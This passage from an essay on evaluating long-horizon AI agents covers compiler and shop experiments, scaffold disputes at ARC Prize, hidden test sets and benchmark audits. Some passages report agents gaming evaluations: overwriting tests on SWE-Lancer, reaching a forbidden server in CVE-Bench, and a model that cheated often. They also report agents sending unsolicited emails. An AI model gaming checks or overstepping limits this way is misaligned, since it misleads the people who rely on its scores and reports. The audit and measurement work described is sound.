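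The record of incidents is more informative than the profits. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic suspects the business may have made money despite the chief executive.

In another incident, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A designer could now add this case to a simulation, but it would have been difficult to anticipate.

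Researchers can therefore use real shops to find problems and simulated ones to measure them. Later simulations are more demanding. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a second version of Vending-Bench, which lasts a simulated year, and an arena where several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. It also points out that researchers can learn little from a final balance about why an agent succeeded or failed, and lists newer evaluations that trace gains and losses to particular actions.

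### Opposite verdicts on one compiler

Readers can disagree completely about a single run even when they accept all the facts. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. It had to compile C well enough to build the Linux operating system. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

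The agents produced 100,000 lines of code without access to the internet. Their compiler can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites. But it relies on GCC, an established free compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produces also run more slowly than those GCC produces, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

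Enthusiasts saw the compiler as months of expert work done in days, but critics thought no competent engineer would release it. One of the first complaints was that it couldn't compile "hello world" without extra set-up. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

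Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply because the project didn't clearly state what it was measuring. The same compiler is a striking success if the goal was to test whether agents can make progress for two weeks on a well-defined program, but a failure if the goal was to test whether they can produce a compiler that programmers would want to use.

To his credit, Carlini wrote that he wanted to find out what models can "just barely achieve", listed the compiler's faults, and warned that it couldn't yet replace a real one. But he didn't say in advance which faults would count as failure, so readers applied their own standards. He could have avoided much of the argument with a sentence such as "Success means building Linux, regardless of speed or code quality."

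It is also unclear how much of the work was the agents' own. Carlini says they worked without active human intervention, and he didn't write the compiler's code, but he put most of his effort into tests and feedback to keep them on track. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault while compiling Linux, he built a new test that compiled most of the files with GCC and only some with the agents' compiler, so that each agent could look for faults in different files. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter checks.

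This help may have been essential, so the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is fair. The project also had a great advantage over most software work because GCC could supply correct answers throughout, much as the original programs do in MirrorCode.

### How much a single run can support

The most obvious weakness of open-world evaluations is their sample size of one. Researchers rarely repeat them, partly because of the cost and partly because each repeat takes up more time from people who haven't agreed to take part in an experiment. A hundred repeats of the app experiment would cost about $99,000 at the original price and give Apple's reviewers a hundred trial apps to check.

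Kapoor and colleagues accept that they can't reliably estimate a success rate from a single run, but they argue that one success can still give an early warning, because what is expensive and unreliable today may soon be cheap and common. Where repeats are affordable, they recommend reporting how success changes with the number of attempts and the budget.

For the same reason, single runs can't rank similar models, but they can reveal large differences. Carlini had tried the compiler project on earlier models in the Claude 4 series. The first ones could barely produce a working compiler. Claude Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced the one that builds Linux. This ranking is convincing without statistics, provided the improvement didn't come mainly from better tests and scaffolding.

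Human help is easier to deal with. Researchers can write rules before the run about which obstacles a person may remove, then record when, why and how anyone steps in. Readers of the app experiment can see all five interventions and decide whether a crash in the scaffold should count against the agent. The rules need care, as the invented phone number shows. It might have been better to penalise only bad guesses and let the agent ask as many questions as it liked.

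The internet causes a problem that is harder to fix, because it changes between runs. An agent that repeats the app experiment next year may find better instructions online, or an account of the first attempt. If it does better, the extra information may be the reason, rather than greater ability. Carlini avoided this by cutting off the internet, which made the setting less realistic. Kirgis and colleagues kept the internet and used questions with no published answers, but each question works only until the paper that answers it is published.

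Published logs are the main answer to the complaint that nobody can repeat these evaluations exactly. Outsiders can't recreate Apple's decision, but they can read what the agent did, look for things the researchers missed and check their claims. The logs of one long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even researchers who use models to search them will probably overlook something.

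Publishing logs can also spoil a question. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one of their two questions because the original study wasn't yet public. For that question, outsiders have to rely on the review and the researchers' summary.

Evaluators who rely on logs discover a mistake only after the agent has made it. In AI Village, a long-running project that gives agents open-ended goals on the live internet, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. In a closed test environment, evaluators can safely discover such behaviour afterwards, but in a real setting the emails may already have reached someone. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend a second agent that watches the first and raises an alarm during the run.

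## Which developers' models can be tested, and on what terms

A study of one long run usually covers one agent, so readers can't tell whether another company's model would have done better. A 40% success rate on a benchmark could, by itself, mean that the agent is weak or that the tasks are very hard. Scores for a dozen models from several developers, all tested under the same published conditions, help to distinguish these explanations. They may also show that the designers built the test around particular models' weak points. That may have happened with APEX-Agents, where experts could make tasks harder after trying them on three models.

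### Capacity and price

METR needs about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. Before those runs, METR's staff set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. They then try it on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold for it, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They score the model on a separate test set because, if they tuned the scaffold on the scored tasks, the score would partly reflect the tuning.

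METR gives priority to measurements that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. It doesn't promise to cover every important model. As of May 8, 2026, its public list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all recent models from leading companies. METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models, so a model's absence doesn't necessarily mean it is weak.

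The models METR added to its list also came from fewer developers over time. In 2025, it added models from xAI and from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. From December 2025 to May 2026, every model it added came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so those updates can't be used to measure how far behind the Chinese developers are.

Price is a barrier even when the tasks are short. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and they score higher by using fewer actions. People took about ten minutes per game, so these aren't long-horizon tasks, but agents use a great deal of text to play them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 12 runs of one model that cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, or about $358,500 in total.

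ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra went over that. Either the limit is out of date or GPT-6 Astra was an exception. If ARC Prize turned down a small developer's model because of cost, that developer would have a fair complaint.

The policy also restricts verified tests of commercial models to companies that earn more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to make its model generally useful, which leaves it less room to tune the model for one benchmark. The reasoning is sensible, but the rule excludes small companies however good their models are. They can post results on a community leaderboard, but ARC Prize doesn't normally verify those results. When it does verify an open-source entry as a new high score, it reimburses up to $2,500 of the costs, about a seventh of what the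 cheapest GPT-6 Astra run cost.

When most benchmarks were lists of questions, anyone could test an unknown company's new model in an afternoon for a few dollars. But if a run costs thousands, someone first has to decide that the model is worth the money. In an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham suggests that it would be reasonable to measure benchmark budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue. By that standard, a $50,000 run is trivial for OpenAI, but a startup with hardly any revenue still can't afford one.

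Another option is to spend a lot once on a test that is cheap to repeat. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* is a set of 82 tasks selected from many agent benchmarks. The selection runs used 226 billion tokens and more than $300,000 of computing, but running a leading agent on the whole set now costs a few hundred dollars, which a small developer can afford. However, the designers chose tasks that are hard for the best models, so a weaker model may fail nearly all of them, and its developer would learn only that it is behind.

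### Where the tasks are allowed to go

Evaluators usually reach a model over the internet, so they send every task to the company that runs the model. If the company stores the tasks, they could end up in its training data. METR and ARC Prize therefore send private tasks only to companies that agree not to keep any data.

This is harder to arrange for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Evaluators often test these through outside hosting companies, and METR has to find one that keeps no data, stays online and runs the model correctly. The last condition matters because a host may compress a model to save money, and readers would then blame the model for errors caused by the compression.

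An evaluator can avoid outside hosts by running the model on its own machines, but it then needs expensive chips and people who know how to run large models on them. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, works with models on a local computer as well as with more than 20 providers.

Entries to the ARC Prize 2026 contest run on limited hardware without internet access, so the hidden tasks never reach an outside provider. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. To fit the model onto one graphics card, Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. The entry scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 within nine hours.

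An open-weight model can be awkward to test through a provider yet the easiest kind to test in complete secrecy. But Frieder's score measures his whole system, including the compression and extra training, so it is little evidence of how the original Qwen model would perform. The method also requires the weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading models.

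Those companies set their own terms when they let outsiders test a model before release. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. In return, METR could read the model's raw reasoning and use a "railfree" version alongside the final one. It also received a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

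METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on one task and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. An outsider might be able to repeat the task, but not the interview.

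Evaluators probably learn more under such terms than they could from the public version alone, but readers can't see what a company asked them to change and can't easily tell what a report leaves out. OpenAI did approve METR's report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, so approval didn't keep out every unfavorable finding.

ARC Prize gives companies less control. It publishes its results within 30 days of a model's release, and sponsors can't delay them. Some of its donors are AI companies, but it names them all, and staff with a stake in a company take no part in decisions about that company's models. ARC Prize can be stricter partly because counting the moves in a game doesn't require interviewing a company's researchers or reading a model's private reasoning.

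### A common scaffold or the developer's own

In July 2026, OpenAI traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance on ARC-AGI-3 to two features of the official scaffold. The scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again with only a list of past moves and brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

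OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder reports. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, it had decided to publish two scores. The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes of its own choosing. The "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's features for keeping hidden reasoning and summarising long histories. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on the hidden games, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100:

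| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

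The effort setting hardly mattered with the adapter but made a large difference on the standard scaffold, where the model did worse with low effort than with none. One possible reason is that a model with no hidden reasoning has to put its thoughts in its visible notes, which the scaffold keeps. But ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. A good harness let GPT-6 Astra use ability it already had. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same two settings, although on the public games rather than the hidden ones.

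The gap persists in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard scaffold, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard scaffold with 81.2%. Comparing OpenAI's 100% with Anthropic's 81.2% would put OpenAI ahead, but Anthropic is ahead when both models use the standard scaffold.

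ARC Prize argues for the common scaffold because it keeps conditions constant across companies, and because ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. OpenAI objects that it trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a test that removes this reasoning measures how they cope with a handicap that customers never impose.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is strong because the two settings are ordinary product features that any customer can turn on. The argument would be much weaker for a scaffold full of hints about the games. The common scaffold may also not be entirely neutral, since identical software can suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older type of interface with fewer features.

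*AgencyBench* shows the same problem on longer work. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, built 32 scenarios, such as developing a board game step by step, which take an agent about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average. They ran six models on ten of the scenarios with three scaffolds, one of their own and one each from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Model | *AgencyBench* scaffold | Anthropic's scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
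|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4% | 53.5% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8% | 71.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 44.6% | 37.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8% | 54.4% | 43.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% |

GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 points on the researchers' scaffold, but Claude led by 12.6 when each model used its own developer's scaffold. Li and colleagues call this a home-field advantage, but only Claude's is large. GPT-5.2 gained 1.3 points on its developer's scaffold, which could easily be chance with ten scenarios, and there was no Google scaffold to test Gemini on.

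Models from other companies also did better on Anthropic's scaffold. GLM-4.6 gained 10.6 points and MiniMax M2 gained 8.6. Li and colleagues suspect that the developers of these two models may have trained them for it. Kimi K2 Thinking came third on the researchers' scaffold and fifth on both others. So even an evaluator who tests every model on the same scaffold affects the ranking by choosing that scaffold.

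If the evaluator can pay for both scores, it is best to publish both with clear labels, as ARC Prize now does. If there is money for only one, the choice should depend on the question. The developer's normal product set-up is better for estimating how much work customers can get from a model. A common scaffold is better for comparing what models can do without special support, as long as readers know that another common scaffold might change the ranking.

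METR's procedure lies between the two. METR picks a suitable scaffold for each model using tasks that don't count towards the score. This also helps small developers, which may have no polished scaffold of their own. But readers have to trust that METR tried equally hard to find a good scaffold for every model.

### Open tasks and hidden tasks

If a benchmark's tasks are public, anyone can look for faults in them and rerun the test. Developers can also train on them, which is worse than training on similar tasks because a model may memorise the answers. Hiding the tasks prevents this only if the developers whose models are tested can't see them.

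The best-known dispute over a developer's access to test problems concerned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard original mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. In January 2025, mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark learned that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors. Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

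Epoch AI then stated publicly what OpenAI owned and could see, and set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on these 50, that would suggest it had learned the answers. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. The model, the computing budget and the set of problems had all changed since December, so the lower score wasn't proof of cheating, but it did show that the earlier 25% was a poor guide to the performance of the model the public could use.

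Holding out some tasks is a weaker check on whether a company trained on the others than it seems. Suppose a model solves a quarter of 300 problems and the company has seen the solutions to 250 of them. Its score on those 250 would have to be about 13 percentage points higher than on the other 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Long-horizon benchmarks have far fewer tasks. With 10 public tasks, 90 hidden ones and a model that passes about half, the gap would have to be about 33 points. The split still keeps most of the tasks secret, but comparing the scores would rarely reveal that a company had trained on the public ones.

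ARC Prize divides its tasks into three groups. Anyone can use the public tasks. The "semi-private" tasks go to commercial providers that promise to keep no data, and ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time. The private tasks are for the contest, where entries run offline, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls them "theoretically free from leakage". ARC Prize also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, which limits how long a leak can matter. Yearly releases would be difficult for a builder who spends 40 hours on each task.

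ARC Prize compares an outside entry's scores on public and semi-private tasks before accepting it. The two scores must be within 3 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-2 and within 15 on ARC-AGI-3, where the two sets of tasks differ more in difficulty. An entry that scores 60% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games could score anywhere from 45% to 75% on the semi-private ones and still pass. One contestant in ARC Prize's 2026 competition said that results on the public games didn't reliably predict results on the hidden leaderboard, so outsiders who can run only the public games learn less than they might expect.

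Some tasks can be made public without giving away an answer, such as Epoch AI's unsolved mathematics problems. Burnham says the bottleneck is finding suitable problems, because each has to be interesting, unsolved and easy to verify. Few kinds of office work offer similar problems.

### Shared software, outside operators and published logs

A common format makes it much easier to run an old test on a new model. Inspect supplies the parts that most evaluations need. Hugging Face's *Evaluating agents with Inspect AI* lists these as datasets, solvers, scorers and structured logs. A solver gets an answer from the model and includes any scaffold. Harbor, the software behind Harbor-Index, translates different agent benchmarks into one format, and Meridian Labs' *Registry* makes all of Harbor's datasets available in Inspect. A developer can start any of them with a single command.

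Shared software could also reduce disagreements between published scores. According to Hugging Face's *Community Evals*, papers, evaluation platforms and developers' descriptions of their models report scores that don't match. In its scheme, each benchmark has a file that specifies how to run the test, in a format based on Inspect's. Anyone can publish a result that follows this specification. The first benchmarks it names are sets of questions, which are much easier to specify than a week of work in a changing environment.

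None of this settles which scaffold is fair or who may see the tasks. ARC Prize's software was already open source when OpenAI objected to it, but this openness let OpenAI find the two settings responsible, change them and measure the difference on public games. ARC Prize then tested a similar set-up on the hidden games, which OpenAI couldn't have done by itself. The dispute ended with two scores, each labelled.

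That outcome also depended on having an operator outside the company. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives the 99.9% score and doesn't mention the adapter. ARC Prize published the 62.7% on the same day. An outside operator is most useful when it runs the test itself, chooses the settings and can publish a result the company dislikes. METR ran its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol and chose the settings, but needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

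Logs let readers check the operator as well. ARC Prize publishes replays that show every move a model made in a game, and OpenAI studied its own model's failed attempts before it blamed the scaffold. But a full log of a hidden task reveals the task. An evaluator could publish the logs for a few public tasks and let a second organisation read the rest under the same secrecy rules. Outsiders would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer depend only on the organisation that produced the score.

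## Who has to be convinced by a benchmark

How much an outsider has to take on trust depends on who the outsider is. An engineer who has the scoring code can find out in a minute whether an empty answer passes. A minister who reads the score in a briefing can't, and has a different question anyway, such as what the score means for jobs. Both are reviewers, people who judge whether the benchmark is good evidence. They differ in what they need to know and in what they can check:

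| Reviewer | Decision | Needs to know | Can usually check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic referee | Whether to publish the benchmark | Whether the design supports the paper's claims | The paper, public data and code |
| Technical auditor | Whether to trust the score | Whether a pass means the agent did the task | Scoring code and, with access, records of runs |
| Official or forecaster | What to plan for | What the score implies outside the test | Mostly other people's summaries |
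| Developer or buyer | Which model to use | How well it does the company's own work | Everything in the company's own tests |

*BetterBench* (2024) provides 46 criteria for judging benchmarks, based on earlier research and interviews with five groups of stakeholders. It separates criteria that the researchers and interviewees agreed on from those that depend on context or are hard for an outsider to assess. Realism seems to belong to the second kind, because only someone who does the work can judge how closely a task resembles it.

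### Academic referees

The AI conference NeurIPS has a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. In 2026, NeurIPS renamed it the Evaluations & Datasets Track, partly because many disagreements about AI come from differences in how people design and report tests. Authors now have to explain which claims their evaluation supports, under what assumptions and within what limits.

Many of NeurIPS's detailed rules concern access to data and code. Every referee must be able to get both at submission without asking the researchers, and NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if they can't. New datasets must be hosted somewhere long-term, such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, and those larger than 4 GB must include a small sample. A team whose main contribution is a benchmark suite or test environment must submit working code. All data and code must be public by the deadline for the final version of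 an accepted paper.

Each dataset also needs a Croissant file, a description in a standard format that software can read. NeurIPS wants the file to cover limitations, biases and personal information, and to give evidence of construct validity. An automated report shows referees whether the file is complete, but they have to judge the evidence themselves.

These rules are awkward for benchmarks with hidden tasks. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors keep a private set to stop models from training on it, but the public part must be the paper's main contribution. A paper on *Agents' Last Exam* would have to rely on its roughly 150 public tasks. The Remote Labor Index has only ten public projects, and FrontierCode has none, so it would probably not qualify in its present form. NeurIPS permits restricted access only when the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data, and a large section of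 the public must be able to apply. Authors therefore can't comply by giving a password only to referees.

No rule excludes a task that researchers ran only once, but NeurIPS tells referees to consider this question for new benchmarks: "Could another team re-run the benchmark from this paper?" Another team could repeat the steps of the App Store experiment, but it couldn't count on Apple making the same decision. The researchers might do better to submit such work as an empirical study, for which code is optional if the paper has enough detail for referees to assess its claims. The instructions to referees are also less strict than the call for papers, since they only encourage code for a new benchmark and let authors justify leaving it out.

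Even with complete records, referees would struggle to check a long run. They have about four weeks to review all their papers and are not allowed to use language models, so they can't read the full logs. Rerunning the test can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Acceptance is therefore better evidence that a benchmark is well designed and its materials are usable than that its published scores are correct.

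Authors submitted papers to NeurIPS by May 6, 2026, and got decisions on September 24, 141 days later. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that leading models can complete would have more than doubled in between. Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode, says on the Epoch AI podcast that the habit of polishing a benchmark in private for months comes from academia. He would like gradual releases and continual improvements, as in open-source software. But NeurIPS can remove a paper if its dataset changes after submission in a way that invalidates the reviews, so authors have a reason to postpone large repairs.

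Published papers often lack details that another team would need. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known papers on how fully they described the benchmark, scaffold, model settings, costs and failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four on older, static benchmarks. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone in one pass, so the averages are rough, but checking whether a paper gives any cost takes little judgment.

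### Technical auditors

An auditor tries to find out whether the agent could have earned its score without doing the work, or done the work without earning the score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned this into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main conditions:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test.
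- **Outcome validity:** the scorer reports a success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

Shortcuts and impossible tasks violate task validity. A scorer that accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones violates outcome validity. The checklist also covers reporting, including whether designers disclose the faults they couldn't remove.

Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table gives some of the errors, along with one from CVE-Bench, a test of hacking websites that the researchers repaired separately:

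| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | About 31 points too high |
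| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Live websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |
| WebArena, web browsing | The scorer accepts empty or padded answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| CVE-Bench | The scorer counts an attack command that may never have run | 32.5% too high |

Two of these faults came from attempts at realism. Customers really ask airlines for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In τ-bench, the correct response to such a request leaves the booking unchanged, but so does doing nothing. The agent that did nothing therefore beat a GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%. A designer could keep the realistic request and also check what the agent told the customer.

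OSWorld's problem is harder to solve because real websites change. By the time of the audit, 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked properly. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment at release instead of relying on live sites. Freezing makes an audit repeatable, but an open-world evaluation would, by design, fail a check for a frozen environment.

Auditors also need to see what agents did. In CVE-Bench, one kind of attack succeeded suspiciously often in trial runs. The agents were supposed to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server, but they could contact it themselves because they were on the same network. Closing this route reduced their success rate by 10%.

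*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) extends this kind of audit to 2,385 run records from 15 agent benchmarks. It links a weakness in the test to an agent's use of that weakness and to the points the agent gained. In paired comparisons, shortcuts inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00. These figures measure how much a shortcut can raise a score when an agent uses one, but not how often agents do so.

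Designers can also apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published scientific models. A second agent calculates the score with standard code, so the first can't use scoring code it wrote itself. The designers also say that the main thing they lack is a baseline from human researchers. That disclosure helps an outside auditor, and it is even more useful to a forecaster who might otherwise compare the agents with scientists.

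A benchmark could pass most of these checks even if its tasks had little practical value. Steunebrink's guide *How to Create a Benchmark* (2026) argues that tasks should have real value to business or industry and that experts in the field should write or specify them. It adds that tasks should be at the edge of what leading models can do, and that results should help diagnose failures as well as give an average score.

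Much of the guide concerns test environments and rubrics. Steunebrink classifies rubric criteria by what they examine, how they are verified, how they affect the score and where they came from. The guide recommends trying a rubric with human judges and using control submissions, whose correct scores the designer already knows. An empty answer is a simple control that would have exposed the fault in τ-bench.

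Tasks at the edge of current ability are the most useful for comparing today's models. A forecaster may also want tasks that no model can do yet, to see how far there is to go. In the podcast, Greg Burnham argues that even a benchmark saturated on the day of its release is useful, because it measures progress that people previously had only a vague impression of.

### Officials and forecasters

Forecasters seldom care about a benchmark's tasks for their own sake. Burnham writes in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* that a good benchmark should address more than whether AI can do one specific task. Getting people to agree on what the result implies is the hard part.

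In late 2022, subject experts and forecasters debated the chances of near-term catastrophe in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Sceptical and worried experts made the same forecasts for MATH and MMLU, benchmarks of maths problems and exam-style questions, but still disagreed about the risk. Open Philanthropy took this as a sign that such benchmarks couldn't settle the dispute. It wanted tests on which a high score would make a sceptic take rapid automation more seriously, and a low score would make a worried expert less worried for now.

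Probability theory shows what such a test needs. Suppose the question is whether agents will soon transform work. Each expert should update their view as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this score if agents will soon transform work) / (chance of this score if they won't)

If a high score is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and nobody should change their mind. Now suppose a high score has a 60% chance if agents will soon transform work and a 10% chance if they won't. The fraction is 6:

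| Evidence | Sceptic's probability | Worried expert's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | 60% |
| One low score | 2% | 40% |
| One high score | 24% | 90% |
| Three independent high scores | 92% | Over 99% |

A single high score moves both experts in the same direction but widens the gap between them from 55 to 66 percentage points. They come close to agreement only after several high scores. Three scores on the same benchmark wouldn't be independent, because the same fault could affect all of them, so different kinds of tests are more persuasive than repeats of one test.

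Both experts also have to accept the 10% figure. The sceptic might think an agent that is little use at work would still have a 50% chance of a high score, perhaps because the tasks are artificial or the scorer is easy to fool. The fraction then falls to 1.2, and the sceptic's probability rises only from 5% to 6%. More realistic tasks and better scoring can make this objection less plausible.

Open Philanthropy had only preliminary evidence that such tests change minds, from a then-unpublished follow-up to the tournament. It also expected sceptics and enthusiasts to draw very different conclusions from the same score on a game.

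*Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effect on jobs, suggests that experts in a field, economists and organisational researchers should decide what counts as realistic completion, acceptable quality and a serious failure in such tests. Machine-learning researchers would supply fixed versions of the tasks and repeatable scoring. The paper also recommends testing sequences of work within an occupation, such as writing a report, coordinating with the people involved and checking the result.

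*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks don't meet the needs of officials who want to use agents in public services. A tax office, for example, may need to know how often an agent would wrongly refuse a refund, and it can't learn that from an average score across many occupations.

### Whether realistic tasks persuade more people

If realism persuades people, GDPval should be persuasive, because professionals based its tasks on their own work. At launch, the best model scored 47.6% against professionals. That score is compatible with very different forecasts of how much of this work AI could soon automate, although it is easy to read as a forecast of nearly half.

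Suppose a professional does five such tasks a week, each taking seven hours. If the agent has a 47.6% chance of doing each one well enough, independently of the others, it would get all five right in only 2.4% of weeks. But the professional could still save time by checking the agent's work for an hour and redoing the failures. Each task would then take an average of 4.7 hours, about a third less. This assumes an hour is enough to spot inadequate work, and GDPval's own experts often disagreed with each other.

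Informed readers such as Burnham have been cautious. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) use GDPval as one of three cases to study what benchmark descriptions leave out. They want designers to state which activity a benchmark represents, the setting, the required product and the result that graders judge. For GDPval, stating these would show how much of a job the tasks leave out.

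These readers are specialists, so their caution doesn't show how employers or the public understand the score. A fair test of whether GDPval persuades people would record the forecasts of sceptical and worried experts before and after they saw its results.

Other cases suggest that realism isn't enough to convince people, and may not be what matters most. METR's graph became famous despite its tidy tasks, probably because its unit is so familiar. Carlini's agents built a compiler, which is about as tangible as software gets, and programmers were still divided over it. Realistic tasks remove the objection that a test has nothing to do with real work, but people can still disagree about how much of that work it covers.

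### Developers and buyers

A company choosing a model wants to know which agent will do its own work best, more than it wants a general forecast. Published scores are often a poor guide to this. In the first week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released major models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that the published numbers alone would rank Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first in agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. He doubts this ranking because companies publish such results with very little information about the scaffold, prompts and tools they used.

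A private test can use the exact set-up the company plans to run. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support suite that covers refunds, cancellations and escalations to a person. The mix of cases can matter as much as the set-up. Suppose a public benchmark gives these three kinds of case equal weight, but 80% of a shop's cases are refunds, 15% are cancellations and 5% are escalations:

| | Model A | Model B |
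|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 70% | 90% |
| Cancellations | 90% | 75% |
| Escalations | 95% | 60% |
| **Public score, equal weights** | **85%** | **75%** |
| **Score on the shop's own mix** | **74%** | **86%** |

Model A beats Model B by 10 points on the public benchmark, but Model B is better for the shop by 12. The public score is valid, but it doesn't measure what the shop needs to know.

The shop could discover this with its own records, if it has enough of them. If it tried each model on a separate random sample of 100 past cases, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 11 points, so a 12-point difference would be barely convincing. Giving both models the same cases would usually make the comparison more precise. A company may have only a few examples of long tasks, in which case it learns more from reading the failures than from the score.

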